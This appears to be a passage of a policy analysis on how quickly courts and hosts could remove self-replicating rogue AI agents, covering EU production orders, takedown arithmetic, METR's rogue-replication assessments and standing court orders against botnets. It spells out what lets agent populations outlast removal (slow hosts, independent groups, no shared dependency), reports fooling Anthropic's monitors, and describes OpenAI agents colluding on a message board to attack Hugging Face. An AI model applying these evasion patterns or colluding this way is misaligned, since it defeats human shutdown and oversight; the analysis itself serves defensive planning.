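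The procedure is faster because companies have to prepare for it before any investigation begins. Every covered provider must name an office or legal representative in the EU with the power to carry out orders, wherever the company stores its data. The rules cover hosting companies, cloud services and domain registries, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firms Orrick (*New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence*, 2026) and McCann FitzGerald (*E-Evidence Regulation*).

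The Singapore host in the invented case would fall under the regulation if it had an office in the EU, had a significant number of customers there, or aimed its marketing at people there. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. Otherwise, the host would be outside the regulation, and the Dutch prosecutor would have to use the older process of asking Singapore for help.

The amount of review an order needs depends on the data requested. For a customer's name, billing details or the internet address needed to identify the customer, a prosecutor can issue the order for any criminal offense, and no authority in the provider's country reviews it first. A judge must approve orders for records of the customer's communications or the contents of files, and the offense must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes some cybercrimes. The judge must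 usually also notify an authority in the provider's country, which has ten days to object, for instance because the order manifestly violates a fundamental right or because the act is not a crime there. If it doesn't object, the provider releases the data after the ten days. The judge can skip this notification if the crime happened in the judge's own country and the person whose data is requested lives there. That exemption will be hard to use against an agent with no person behind the account.

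According to ComplexDiscovery, a production order goes by default to the data's "controller", the party that decides what happens to the data, rather than to a company that stores it on the controller's behalf. For files on a rented server, the controller is usually the customer, but with a rogue agent there may be no controller to answer the order. Investigators may turn to the host if reasonable efforts fail to identify the controller, or if approaching the controller could harm the investigation. They would probably get the data eventually, but they would first have to show that one of these exceptions applies.

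Orrick describes an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life or safety. The regulation's definition also includes threats to critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, but only where disrupting it would put people's lives, physical integrity or safety in imminent danger. Financial loss alone does not qualify, so the invented agent with its fraudulent invoices would fall under the ten-day limit, however many companies it cheated. If it attacked a hospital's computers while patients depended on them, the eight-hour limit could apply.

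American providers may face a conflict of laws. A US statute generally bars them from disclosing the contents of communications to foreign governments. Negotiations on an EU CLOUD Act agreement that would lift the ban began in 2019 but had not produced one by August 2026. A provider that believes an order would force it to break another country's law has ten days to object. If the issuing authority insists, a court in that authority's country weighs the interests on both sides and can uphold the order anyway. The objection and court review are likely to take more than eight hours.

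For countries outside the EU, the main new instrument is a second additional protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. It provides for direct requests to providers and faster cooperation in emergencies. It had not yet entered into force in July 2026, when Europol and Eurojust noted that it sets no binding deadlines comparable to the EU's.

### The first months of the new rules

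The regulation took effect before most governments were ready. Member states had until February 18, 2026, to pass laws requiring providers to name a recipient for orders. In March the Commission sent formal warnings to 22 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully done so, and most still had not finished a week before the regulation took effect. Denmark does not take part in the regulation.

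In late September, Loupia (2026) reported in *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* that French magistrates could not use the orders because France still lacked a national law, while German and Italian judges could already obtain data in ten days or eight hours. Several French magistrates had appealed to the government.

The computer system meant to carry the orders was unfinished as well. In June, EuroISPA, an association of internet providers, estimated that its members would need at least 18 months to connect to it once they had confirmed technical specifications, which no country had yet issued. Until the system works, authorities and providers must use another secure channel. Even afterwards, under the technical rules, evidence of more than 25 megabytes must go by other means, and a copy of even a small server's disk is far larger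 than that.

Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, noted on September 25 that European authorities had nevertheless begun issuing orders. Two months later, prosecutors who specialize in cybercrime met for two days to discuss how to adapt to the new rules, according to Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026). Neither source gives the number of orders or the share that providers answered on time, and no such statistics seem to exist yet. The legal deadlines are ten days and eight hours, but how long providers actually take is still unknown.

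The new rules may start slowly. Only 8 percent of the police officers whom Europol and Eurojust surveyed were very familiar with them, and 40 percent did not know them at all. The number of orders could also become a problem. According to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for law firms, Ireland's justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, expects more than 600 providers to name a recipient in Ireland and to receive hundreds of thousands of production orders a year. At OIA in Washington, a growing number of requests and too few staff caused long delays. Something similar could happen at the companies, although the threat of a fine gives them a stronger reason to hire than OIA had.

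### What keeps running after an eight-hour order

Even if every provider met its deadline, the new orders would not stop a rogue agent, because both apply only to "electronic evidence". The regulation, as reproduced by EU Monitor, defines this as data the provider has in storage when the order arrives, whether about a subscriber, communications or their content. A host could deliver the customer's name, the connection logs and a copy of the disk within eight hours, and the agent could still send invoices from the same machine. If the agent contacted a new server the next morning, the investigator would need another order to get the record of that connection.

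Investigators can still use the data to prepare a shutdown. The logs might help them find the second machine with the restart script or the service that stores the backup, and they could then try to have everything disabled at the same time. The server stays online while they search, so the agent has no outage to react to. Money is harder to trace this way because the regulation excludes financial services, and requests for payment records may have to take the slower route. An order may also alert the host to what its customer is doing. The host can then close the account under its own contract, but the regulation does not require it to.

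Even if the EU went further and let a judge have any server in the Union shut down within eight hours, and the police found each new copy of the agent the moment it started, the agent could stay online most of the time. If the host took the full eight hours to comply and the agent needed one hour to restart, it would be online for eight of every nine hours. Such an order would still be far better than anything mutual legal assistance can offer, and it might spare many victims. But to keep the agent offline most of the time, the authorities would have to remove each copy faster than the agent can start the next one.

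Investigators can sometimes avoid a cross-border request. Kent mentions joint investigations, which American agencies may enter when a crime has victims or suspects in the United States. If the invoices had also reached companies in Singapore, the police there could open their own case and ask a local court to act against the local host, with no foreign request to convert. The Dutch prosecutor would have to persuade them that the case deserved their time, then do the same in the next country. How long this takes depends on the people involved, and there are no figures for it.

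For now, premise 2 holds for mutual legal assistance and, in most cases, for the European Investigation Order. It no longer holds for stored data from a provider that the e-Evidence Regulation covers, if the requesting country has its law in place and the provider meets the deadline. The table compares the legal time limits with the times that requesters have reported.

| Instrument | Deadline | Typical time | Effect |
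|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order against a company within the court's reach | Set by the judge | One day in Microsoft's 2026 case | Can stop a service |
| Letter rogatory | None | More than a year, if an answer comes | Usually delivers evidence |
| Mutual legal assistance | No general limit | Median of 150 days (UN, 2013); average of 10 months (US panel, 2013); up to 13 months (Britain, 2015); 3 to 6 months (Canadian police, 2025) | Usually delivers evidence; can include seizing a server |
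| European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days | No published average; some authorities miss the deadline | Delivers evidence |
| European Production Order | 10 days | No figures yet | Delivers stored data; the server keeps running |
| European Production Order in an emergency | 8 hours | No figures yet | Delivers stored data; the server keeps running |
| European Preservation Order | Without undue delay | No figures yet | Keeps stored data for 60 days, or 90 with an extension; the server keeps running |

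## When copies appear faster than they are removed

An agent that runs as a single copy and moves whenever a host removes it stays online most of the time unless hosts remove it within minutes. If the agent also multiplies, hosts have more time to act, provided they only aim to stop its numbers from growing. Most could take hours to remove each copy, and a few could take days. But almost every host has to act, because a small number of very slow ones can sustain the whole population.

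### One copy that keeps moving

After each removal, the agent spends $R$ hours getting started again and then runs for $T$ hours until the next removal, where $R$ is the redeployment time and $T$ the takedown time. It is therefore running for this share of the time:

$$f = \frac{T}{T+R}.$$

The table gives the results for a redeployment time of one hour and a month of 30 days.

| Takedown time | Share of time running | Hours running per month | Rentals per month |
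|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 99.99% | almost 720 | one every ten months |
| 8 hours | 89% | 640 | 80 |
| 30 minutes | 33% | 240 | 480 |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 55 | 665 |

The 300-day takedown time corresponds to the ten-month average for mutual legal assistance. A takedown time of 8 hours is 900 times shorter, but it reduces the agent's running time by only 11 percent. To keep the agent running no more than a tenth of the time, the host would have to take down each copy within a ninth of the redeployment time, which is less than seven minutes here.

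The number of rentals changes far more. Suppose the agent loses a prepaid balance of $10 with each closed account. If takedowns take 300 days, the loss is negligible. If they take 8 hours, it loses $800 a month. At 30 minutes, it loses $4,800 a month and needs 480 new accounts, some of them with hosts that check identities. Fast takedowns may therefore defeat the agent by using up its money and identities, even while it is still online a third of the time.

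When takedown times vary, $T$ in the formula is their mean, which can be very different from the typical case. Suppose 95 percent of hosts remove the agent within an hour of its start and the other 5 percent take 300 days, or 7,200 hours. The median takedown time is one hour, but the mean is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 7{,}200 \approx 361 \text{ hours},$$

so the agent runs 99.7 percent of the time. If it picks hosts at random, it goes through 19 fast ones on average before it reaches a slow one. Each fast host costs it two hours, one running and one restarting. After about 38 hours, it has found a server that it can keep for ten months.

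### Copies that make copies

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts a system as a member of a population only if it is active and can help add others. Copying files or restarting on a new server does not increase the count. By this definition, the agent in the table has a population of one while it runs and zero while it restarts.

Qu and colleagues call a line of copies a lineage and say that it persists when

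$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

that is, when new working copies come online at a higher rate than existing ones disappear. They do not put numbers to the two rates. To express the condition in hours, suppose each copy produces another working copy every $c$ hours on average and lasts $T$ hours. In any hour, $N$ copies then produce $N/c$ new ones and lose $N/T$, so the population changes at the rate

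$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(\frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{T}\right).$$

The population of copies grows if $T$, the average lifetime of a copy, is greater than $c$, the average time a copy takes to make another, because each copy then makes more than one other on average ($T/c$) during its lifetime. The time spent on failed attempts counts toward $c$, so an agent that needs 12 hours per attempt and succeeds half the time has a $c$ of 24 hours.

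A growing population can do without the copies it loses, so redeployment time no longer appears. The interval $c$ replaces it and may be much longer. Qu and colleagues expect an agent to reproduce only after it has saved enough for a second server while paying for its own.

Suppose each copy makes another every 24 hours on average ($c$ = 24 hours). If every host took eight hours to remove a copy, each copy would produce an average of one-third of a new copy before it was removed, and the population would die out. With the same eight-hour removal time, a single agent that moves between hosts would be online 89 percent of the time. If every host took 300 days, each copy would produce 300 others.

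Agents that hijack servers could have a much shorter $c$. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that their agents needed for one replication with the security company Mandiant's estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted ten days and replicated at that speed throughout would create between 240 and 480 others. Air and colleagues do not expect this rate outside the laboratory, where an agent would first have to find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, a search they think is probably the main bottleneck. The ten-day figure is also a poor guide to how long a copy would last on a rented server, since the host may take more or less time to notice that a paying customer is a rogue agent.

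### A few slow hosts

With the same mix of hosts as before and a $c$ of 24 hours, a copy lasts 361 hours and leads to about 15 others on average. Nearly all of these come from the slow hosts, where each copy leads to an average of 300 others, compared with 1/24 on a fast host.

Making the fast hosts faster would barely help. Even if they acted within a minute, each copy would still leave an average of 15 others. But if the slow hosts took 19 days instead of 300, that average would fall just below one and the population would shrink. With a ten-day legal procedure for the slow hosts, the average would be about half. That procedure would be fast enough to shrink the population as long as the other 95 percent of hosts acted within an hour, although it would be far too slow to keep a single moving agent offline.

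Slow hosts could also become rarer. If $s$ is the share of copies that land on a slow host, the population shrinks when

$$(1-s)\times 1 + 7{,}200\,s < 24, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s < \frac{23}{7{,}199} \approx \frac{1}{313}.$$

Growth stops only if $s$, the share of rentals that come from slow hosts, is below about 1 in 300. A slow host with few free machines therefore matters less than a large one.

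Even with an average of 15, most lineages that start with one copy would end almost immediately. Nineteen out of 20 first copies land on a fast host, where each has about a 4 percent chance of producing another before its removal. If copies appear at random times, about 95 percent of single-copy lineages die out, and the few that reach a slow host almost certainly grow. With 20 initial copies on randomly chosen hosts, the chance that at least one lineage survives is about two thirds, and with 60 it is 96 percent. An agent that restarts after every removal can keep trying until it reaches a slow host.

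*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same branching-process mathematics to agents that start other agents. In one test, each agent made eight attempts, and a check approved each attempt with a fixed probability. When an average of 0.9 attempts per agent succeeded, no population reached 100,000 agents, but 21 percent did when the average was 1.1. When the average was 3, populations that escaped control reached 100,000 in a median of 11 generations.

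With eight attempts per agent, the population can grow if the check approves more than one attempt in eight. A check that refused 80 percent of attempts would still let through 1.6 new agents for each existing one. Similarly, hosts' identity checks could turn away most of the rogue agents that try to sign up and still fail to contain them, if the agents can keep trying.

### Choice of host, money and shared risks

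The calculation assumes that copies land on hosts at random, that money never runs out, and that hosts remove copies independently. Real agents and investigators would probably violate all three assumptions, in ways that can help either side.

An agent need not choose its hosts at random. If every copy rented from the same host as its parent, a lineage that reached a slow host would stay there, and each copy would produce 300 others. Making slow hosts rarer would then make a lineage less likely to find one, but would not stop its growth afterwards. The agents wouldn't have to work out which hosts are slow. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts natural selection among agents of this kind, because copies inherit their parent's text files along with any changes, and the versions that spread best become more common. Copies that happen to prefer slow hosts would last longer and pass on the preference.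 But investigators could also learn where copies survive and concentrate there.

Growth estimates that assume unlimited money become unrealistic within weeks. If the number of copies doubled every day and nobody removed any, one copy would become more than a billion in 30 days, far more than anyone could rent servers for. Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation similarly assumes that computing power and stolen credentials do not become scarce. Where that assumption fails, they suggest lowering the number of new agents per success.

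For a poor agent, $c$ could be months. Qu and colleagues' figures suggest a surplus of about $32 a week. If a parent had to give each copy a month's rent for a single GPU, or $720 at the lowest price, it would have to save for 22.5 weeks, or about 158 days. Under the mixed-host assumptions, each copy would then make an average of only 0.1 further copies before it was removed. Even if every host took 150 days, the median for mutual legal assistance in the UN study, the average would stay just below one. The legal process would be barely fast enough, and only because the agent was so poor. An agent with savings could multiply much faster at first. The $114,072 in the last Spore.fun agent's wallet would have paid a month's rent for 158 copies. However, *Reachability, Not Observation* finds that a fixed budget can contain a population whose approval rate would otherwise let it grow.

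If removals are independent, each copy faces the same risk of removal however many others there are. This is too optimistic if one office has to handle every case. Suppose an office can have five copies removed a day, and each copy produces another every 24 hours. The office can hold a population of five steady, but from six upwards copies appear faster than it can remove them, and the gap widens every day. The office can therefore control a small population but not a larger one of identical copies. However, a larger population may be easier to notice, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest that the share of agents lost could rise with the population for this reason.

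If all copies share a dependency, such as a wallet or an account with a model supplier, one decision to cut it off can end the lineage, even if each copy has been leaving 15 others behind. If investigators have a 10 percent chance each month of finding and cutting off such a dependency, the population has only a 28 percent chance of lasting a year, no matter how quickly it grows.

### Removing many copies at once

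If copies multiply independently, a coordinated removal that misses some of them reduces their number only temporarily, as with the network of household devices. A population that loses 99 percent of its copies needs 6.6 doublings to recover, which takes less than a week if numbers double daily. Removing every copy would end the lineage, provided nobody could restart it from a backup.

A nearly complete removal may also succeed by chance when growth is weak. *Reachability, Not Observation* gives an average of 1.1 new agents per existing agent. At that rate, a lineage that starts from one survivor has a 79 percent chance of dying out. With ten survivors, the chance that all their lineages die out is only about 9 percent.

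Copies that work together could be more vulnerable to a partial removal. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that combine their efforts to break into computers and start more agents there. Their equation is

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the average length of an attempt, $p(N)$ the chance that $N$ agents succeed together, $\kappa$ the number of agents that a success adds per existing agent, and $\mu$ the share of agents lost during an attempt. The population grows when $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$. If the agents worked separately, the chance of success would not depend on $N$, and neither would the condition for growth.

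Crawley and Tanaka model how $p$ rises with $N$ by treating a break-in as a search through a tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work and turns a constant fraction of the remaining failures into successes. They also assume that the group's useful work rises as a power of its size. The failure rate therefore falls by the same proportion each time the group doubles.

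Suppose a group of ten agents fails 70 percent of the time, and each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by a tenth. Suppose also that a success adds half as many agents as there already are, and that a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt. The population then needs a success rate above 40 percent to grow. A group of 100 succeeds about 51 percent of the time, so on average it gains 25 agents per attempt and loses 20. A group of ten gains 1.5 on average and loses two. The threshold is about 28 agents, so if an operation removed 75 of the 100, the remaining 25 would dwindle without further action.

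Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. It is unknown whether AI agents would show it outside an equation. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not offer it for precise predictions, but they cite experiments in which coordinated teams outperformed a single agent at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Agents that simply rent servers with their own money need each other less, so removing some of them would probably only set them back.

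Someone would also have to organize the operation, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere once a population is spread across open networks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly says there is "no single plug to pull" for powerful AI systems that run across many computers. The police forces that acted against Emotet did coordinate, but they were dealing with a known criminal operation and could also arrest people.

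### METR's two assessments

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues' summary, it defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's post for the view that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control, and concludes that shutting down servers would become ineffective once an AI system could replicate reliably.

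In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also cites the post and thinks it could be "extraordinarily difficult" to shut down a catastrophically dangerous agent of this kind. He refers to a report by the research organization RAND that explored measures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. He writes that even these might not be enough, because some data centers are shielded against such pulses. But he also expects that some agents able to replicate might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm.

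The strongest reason for this pessimism is that a population could split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own accounts, wallet and security. Finding one group would then reveal little about the others. Takedowns would be slow because investigators would have to detect each group, and the groups would share no dependency that could be cut off. A simultaneous removal would miss every group that investigators had not yet found.

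METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from 2026, covers agents built on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR found them much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent's moves than at engineering tasks with easily checked results.

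A company that controls the machines, as in the ROME case, needs no court order to stop the agents, unlike a prosecutor dealing with a foreign host. It can revoke credentials and shut down whole clusters at once, including copies it has not individually identified. The agents also all depend on the company for computing power. METR's 2026 finding covers this case, where all copies can be removed at once and share a dependency. METR's 2024 threat model covers agents that have escaped both conditions, so the 2026 finding doesn't refute it.

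The 2026 finding also depends on the company looking for the agents. To test Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company posing as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

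In the Hugging Face incident that summer, however, detection took weeks. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had collaborated on a message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the company missed that and later chances to discover what was happening. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and, according to Axios, wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Such procedures could cut takedown time inside the company to minutes, but would not reach a copy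 on someone else's server.

METR's conclusion applies only to agents "as of February and March 2026", as quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the following months, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

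## Standing orders that cover servers and addresses not yet known

Premise 3, that each order reaches one host or a few, describes how courts usually draft their orders. A standing order leaves the list of targets open. It identifies the defendants, even if only as unknown persons, describes the conduct it forbids, and sets the test that a new target must meet. Countries differ widely on who decides whether a target meets that test. In American suits against hackers, a judge or someone the judge appoints decides. In Italy's system against illegal football streams, the owner of the broadcasting rights decides, and access providers have 30 minutes to act.

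### Suing hackers whose names nobody knows

The computers in a botnet often find the server that sends them instructions by looking up its domain name. If the registry changes the entry for that name, the computers connect to a different server. The hackers' server keeps running, whatever country it is in, but it loses contact with the computers it controlled.

*How to Fight Foreign Hackers With Civil Litigation* (Dwyer, Peretti and Skahill, 2022) describes how companies get American courts to order this. The company sues "John Does", often in the Eastern District of Virginia because Verisign, the .com registry, is based there. It files under seal and asks for a temporary restraining order, so that the hackers get no warning. After the judge grants the order, the court unseals the case and the company emails the legal papers to the addresses the hackers used to register the domains. The hackers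 don't respond, and the court grants a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case is pending, and eventually a default judgment. Between 2010 and May 2022, Microsoft won orders in 24 such cases and took over more than 16,000 domains.

One of these cases ran for years because the defendants, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, kept replacing the domains they lost. Microsoft calls the group Strontium, and it is also known as Fancy Bear. In August 2016, a judge in Virginia let Microsoft take over 22 of its domains. According to The Daily Beast's *Putin’s Hackers Now Under Attack—From Microsoft*, the group registered new names almost as soon as Microsoft began redirecting the old ones, and Microsoft returned to court for a supplemental order. By March 2017, Microsoft had gone back to court five times and held 70 domains.

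To speed this up, the court appointed a retired judge as a special master to oversee the requests on its behalf. Microsoft's analysts look for new domains that fit the group's habits, such as its choice of registrars, webmail providers and words, and submit the evidence to the special master. If the special master decides that it meets the test in the order, the registry transfers the domain to Microsoft. Dwyer and colleagues describe the same arrangement in Microsoft's case against Phosphorus, an Iranian group. A court in Washington issued four supplemental injunctions in that case before it let a special master approve the seizure of any new domain that Microsoft could link to the group.

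The wording of the orders makes these additions possible. SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft* quotes the 2017 judgment against Strontium, which permanently bars two John Does from "intentionally accessing and sending malicious software or code" to Microsoft and its customers, spying on customers' networks, or misusing Microsoft's trademarks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) against another group, Thallium, uses almost the same words and also binds anyone "in active concert or participation" with the defendants. Because the ban applies to people and their conduct, Strontium would violate the old order if it registered a domain years later and used it to attack Microsoft's customers, and Microsoft would not need a new lawsuit.

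In July 2017, Microsoft asked the court for about 9,000 unregistered domain names that its software predicted the hacking group Strontium might choose. The names combined words the group liked, as in "infomicrosoftcenter" and "statistic-security-microsoft". But a researcher at the security company ThreatConnect had just found 60 more domains that probably belonged to Strontium, most of them registered since February, and many had more generic names than before. The researcher thought the group might be trying to avoid companies that watched for its earlier style of name. Such a change would also make predictions based on the group's old habits stop working.

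Some malware uses a fixed algorithm to compute a list of domain names that infected computers try if they lose contact with their current server. An investigator who extracts the algorithm can compute the same list ahead of time. According to Dwyer and colleagues, American courts have granted orders covering such names.

The closest equivalent in the invented case is the restart script on the agent's second machine. If the script contains a fixed list of hosts, an investigator who obtains it can see where the agent will go and warn those hosts. A more capable agent could choose a new host only when it needs one, so there would be no list to find.

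### How quickly a court adds a target

By August 2018, Microsoft had used the Strontium order 12 times in two years, or once every two months, to shut down 84 fake websites. If these and the earlier figures were counted the same way, Microsoft seized 70 domains in the first six actions and only 14 in the next six. The batches may have shrunk because a standing procedure makes it worthwhile to go after just two or three names at once. The hackers may also have become better at choosing names that Microsoft didn't notice.

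The pace then dropped. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberattacks targeting Ukraine* (2022) gives a total of 15 actions and more than 100 domains before April 6, 2022, so the company had taken only three more actions in over three and a half years. That day, Microsoft obtained an order for seven more domains, which Strontium had been using against Ukrainian media organizations and against government bodies and think tanks in the United States and the EU.

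Microsoft wrote that its legal process produces "rapid court decisions", but its announcements count the extensions without timing them. The best available dates come from a newer case, against the unknown people behind two malware programs. The docket in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) shows these steps in a federal court in Miami:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since complaint |
|---|---|---|
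| June 10 | Microsoft files the complaint under seal | 0 |
| June 11 | The judge issues a temporary restraining order | 1 |
| June 23 | Microsoft asks the judge to modify it | 13 |
| June 25 | The judge issues a modified order | 15 |
| July 7 | The judge issues a preliminary injunction | 27 |

The judge took one day to issue the original order and two days to modify it. Federal rules limit a temporary restraining order to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the modified order came on the fourteenth day, so the judge may have issued it partly to keep the restrictions in force. Two days is still a reasonable guess at how long a busy judge needs to revise an order for a company with experienced lawyers. A special master with fewer other cases might be faster.

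The two days don't include finding the targets. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, who worked on these cases for Microsoft, explain in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023) that the company first spends time mapping as much of the hackers' infrastructure as it can, and only then files suit quickly. In the Strontium case, Microsoft also spent nine months trying to identify the hackers, using 52 subpoenas in the United States and 46 informal inquiries abroad. It found bitcoin payments, prepaid cards and connections through the anonymizing network Tor, but didn't learn any names.

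In another case, a court issued a supplemental injunction in 2024 against three defendants in Vietnam who had reopened their illegal marketplace under a new domain, according to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft. Their business relied on bots that got past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that kept the OpenLife agents from opening accounts. Later that year, Microsoft and the US Department of Justice seized more than 100 websites from Star Blizzard, another Russian group. Microsoft wrote in *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* (2024) that it expected the group to rebuild and planned to use the same court case to seize whatever it set up next.

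The US government can apply for such orders itself. In its case against Evgeniy Bogachev and others over the Gameover Zeus botnet, a court granted a temporary restraining order on May 28, 2014, and then amended the injunction that followed at least four times, as the title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Amended Preliminary Injunction* indicates. But when the department asked for broader authority in *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets*, courts could grant these injunctions only against certain kinds of fraud and illegal wiretapping. False invoices sent by email would probably count as fraud, but an agent that only hijacks processors to mine cryptocurrency might not be covered.

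A standing order can be worth having even if the defendants never stop. The seizures probably cost Strontium little money, since its domains cost about $10 each, or roughly $840 for all 84. But the hackers also had to set up replacements and reconnect them to their malware, which takes skilled work. Microsoft also identified 122 victims it hadn't known about by watching which computers contacted the seized domains, and it had the victims' internet providers warn them.

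### Thirty minutes to block a football stream

Italy has a much faster procedure. Under a law passed in July 2023, a company that owns the rights to a broadcast can report a domain name or internet address to Piracy Shield, a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Italian access providers must then block that domain or address within 30 minutes. The rightsholder uploads evidence of the illegal stream and is legally responsible for its accuracy. The platform stores the evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the access provider examines it before the block takes effect.

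AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocked addresses. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute* (2025), reconstructed it from a list leaked on GitHub. Whoever posted the list described it as random data, so the researchers checked the entries against two websites that show whether an address is blocked, one run by AGCOM and one by an Italian access provider. They verified nearly all the entries. The reconstructed list covers about 99 percent of the addresses and 94 percent of the names that the provider reported as blocked in June 2025.

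From February 2024 to June 2025, rightsholders submitted 3,782 requests, four fifths of them on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The requests covered 10,918 addresses and 42,654 domain names, or about 22 addresses and 87 names a day. No court could handle that many additions one at a time, even with a special master.

On June 4, 2025, 98.6 percent of the addresses were still blocked, although the matches had long been over. More than half of the domain names had been released, mostly ones blocked in the early months. The platform was originally built for at most 18,000 names, so AGCOM probably had to release old ones to make room.

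Permanent blocks are a problem because internet addresses change hands. A host may give an address to a new customer, and companies also lease ranges of addresses for a limited time. The next customer inherits the block and may not know why Italians can't reach the site. Sommese and colleagues found 451 addresses still on the list that were leased out after being blocked. A Portuguese hosting company discovered the problem only because its email to Italian customers stopped arriving.

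Lawful sites can also share an address with an illegal stream. In the platform's first month, a rightsholder reported an address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, a request to block a Google domain cut off Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

To measure the lasting damage, Sommese and colleagues looked for other domain names that depended on blocked addresses or names. They found 7,114, of which 1,931 still responded as websites, and inspected those by hand. They classified 510 as lawful sites unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites, and could not classify the other 804. The 510 lawful sites included hotels, restaurants, an Italian car mechanic and a nunnery, and 131 blocked addresses accounted for 508 of them. The researchers found another 665 lawful sites that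 had been affected earlier. These numbers are minimums, because the method could miss sites that had closed or were absent from their domain data.

In the same study, 61 percent of the 6,630 blocked domain names with historical records began to use at least one address that was not on the list. Nearly a quarter started using IPv6, a newer type of internet address that the platform could block but never had. Some of these changes may have had ordinary technical reasons, but a viewer whose name lookup was unfiltered could still reach many of the streams again. No figures show how many viewers gave up. An earlier Dutch study that Sommese and colleagues cite found that a court-ordered block of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay did not reduce the share of people using it.

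AGCOM and the Italian parliament have changed the rules in response to errors without slowing the system down. Since October 2024, the owner of a blocked address can ask AGCOM to lift the block within five days, if they show that nothing illegal is happening there. In 2025, the regulator opened the website for checking individual addresses. The amended law also allows blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, a term it does not define, so a rightsholder no longer has to show that an address has no lawful use. Elisa Giomi, an AGCOM commissioner, has called for the platform's suspension.

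### Spain's blocks during matches

In December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona ordered Spanish access providers to block addresses that carry illegal streams of the football league LALIGA. The blocks began in February 2025. A month later, LALIGA's president said providers were blocking around 3,000 addresses every weekend.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effects in the first half of 2026. OONI is a nonprofit that collects connection tests from volunteers' devices. It counted an address as blocked if more than 90 percent of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network in a given hour failed, while fewer than 1 percent failed from a computer in Germany. It looked up the addresses of 9.2 million domain names to estimate which websites were affected.

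OONI found 7,441 blocked addresses and 554,507 domain names that were fully or partly unavailable at some time during a match. In a typical match window, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses disrupted more than 400,000 names at once. The affected sites included several branches of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo. The illegal streaming sites make up a tiny part of the total.

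The damage is so large because Cloudflare places thousands of unrelated websites behind the same address and uses the name in each visitor's request to tell them apart. An access provider that blocks the address cuts off every site behind it. Cloudflare accounted for 90 percent of the affected names, and 18,592 more shared a single address at the website builder Squarespace. Most of the blocked addresses were found blocked on the network of one provider, Digi Mobil, which intercepted encrypted connections to them. These 7,334 addresses hosted fewer than 11,000 names, so the number of blocked addresses is a poor guide to overblocking.

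The thousandfold difference between the Spanish and Italian totals is not a reliable measure of the difference in harm. Sommese and colleagues confirmed each of their 510 sites by hand, whereas OONI inferred the affected names from lookups, some of them made weeks or months after the match. The Spanish blocks can recur every weekend but usually end soon after the final whistle, while affected sites in Italy were blocked for customers there for about 320 days on average.

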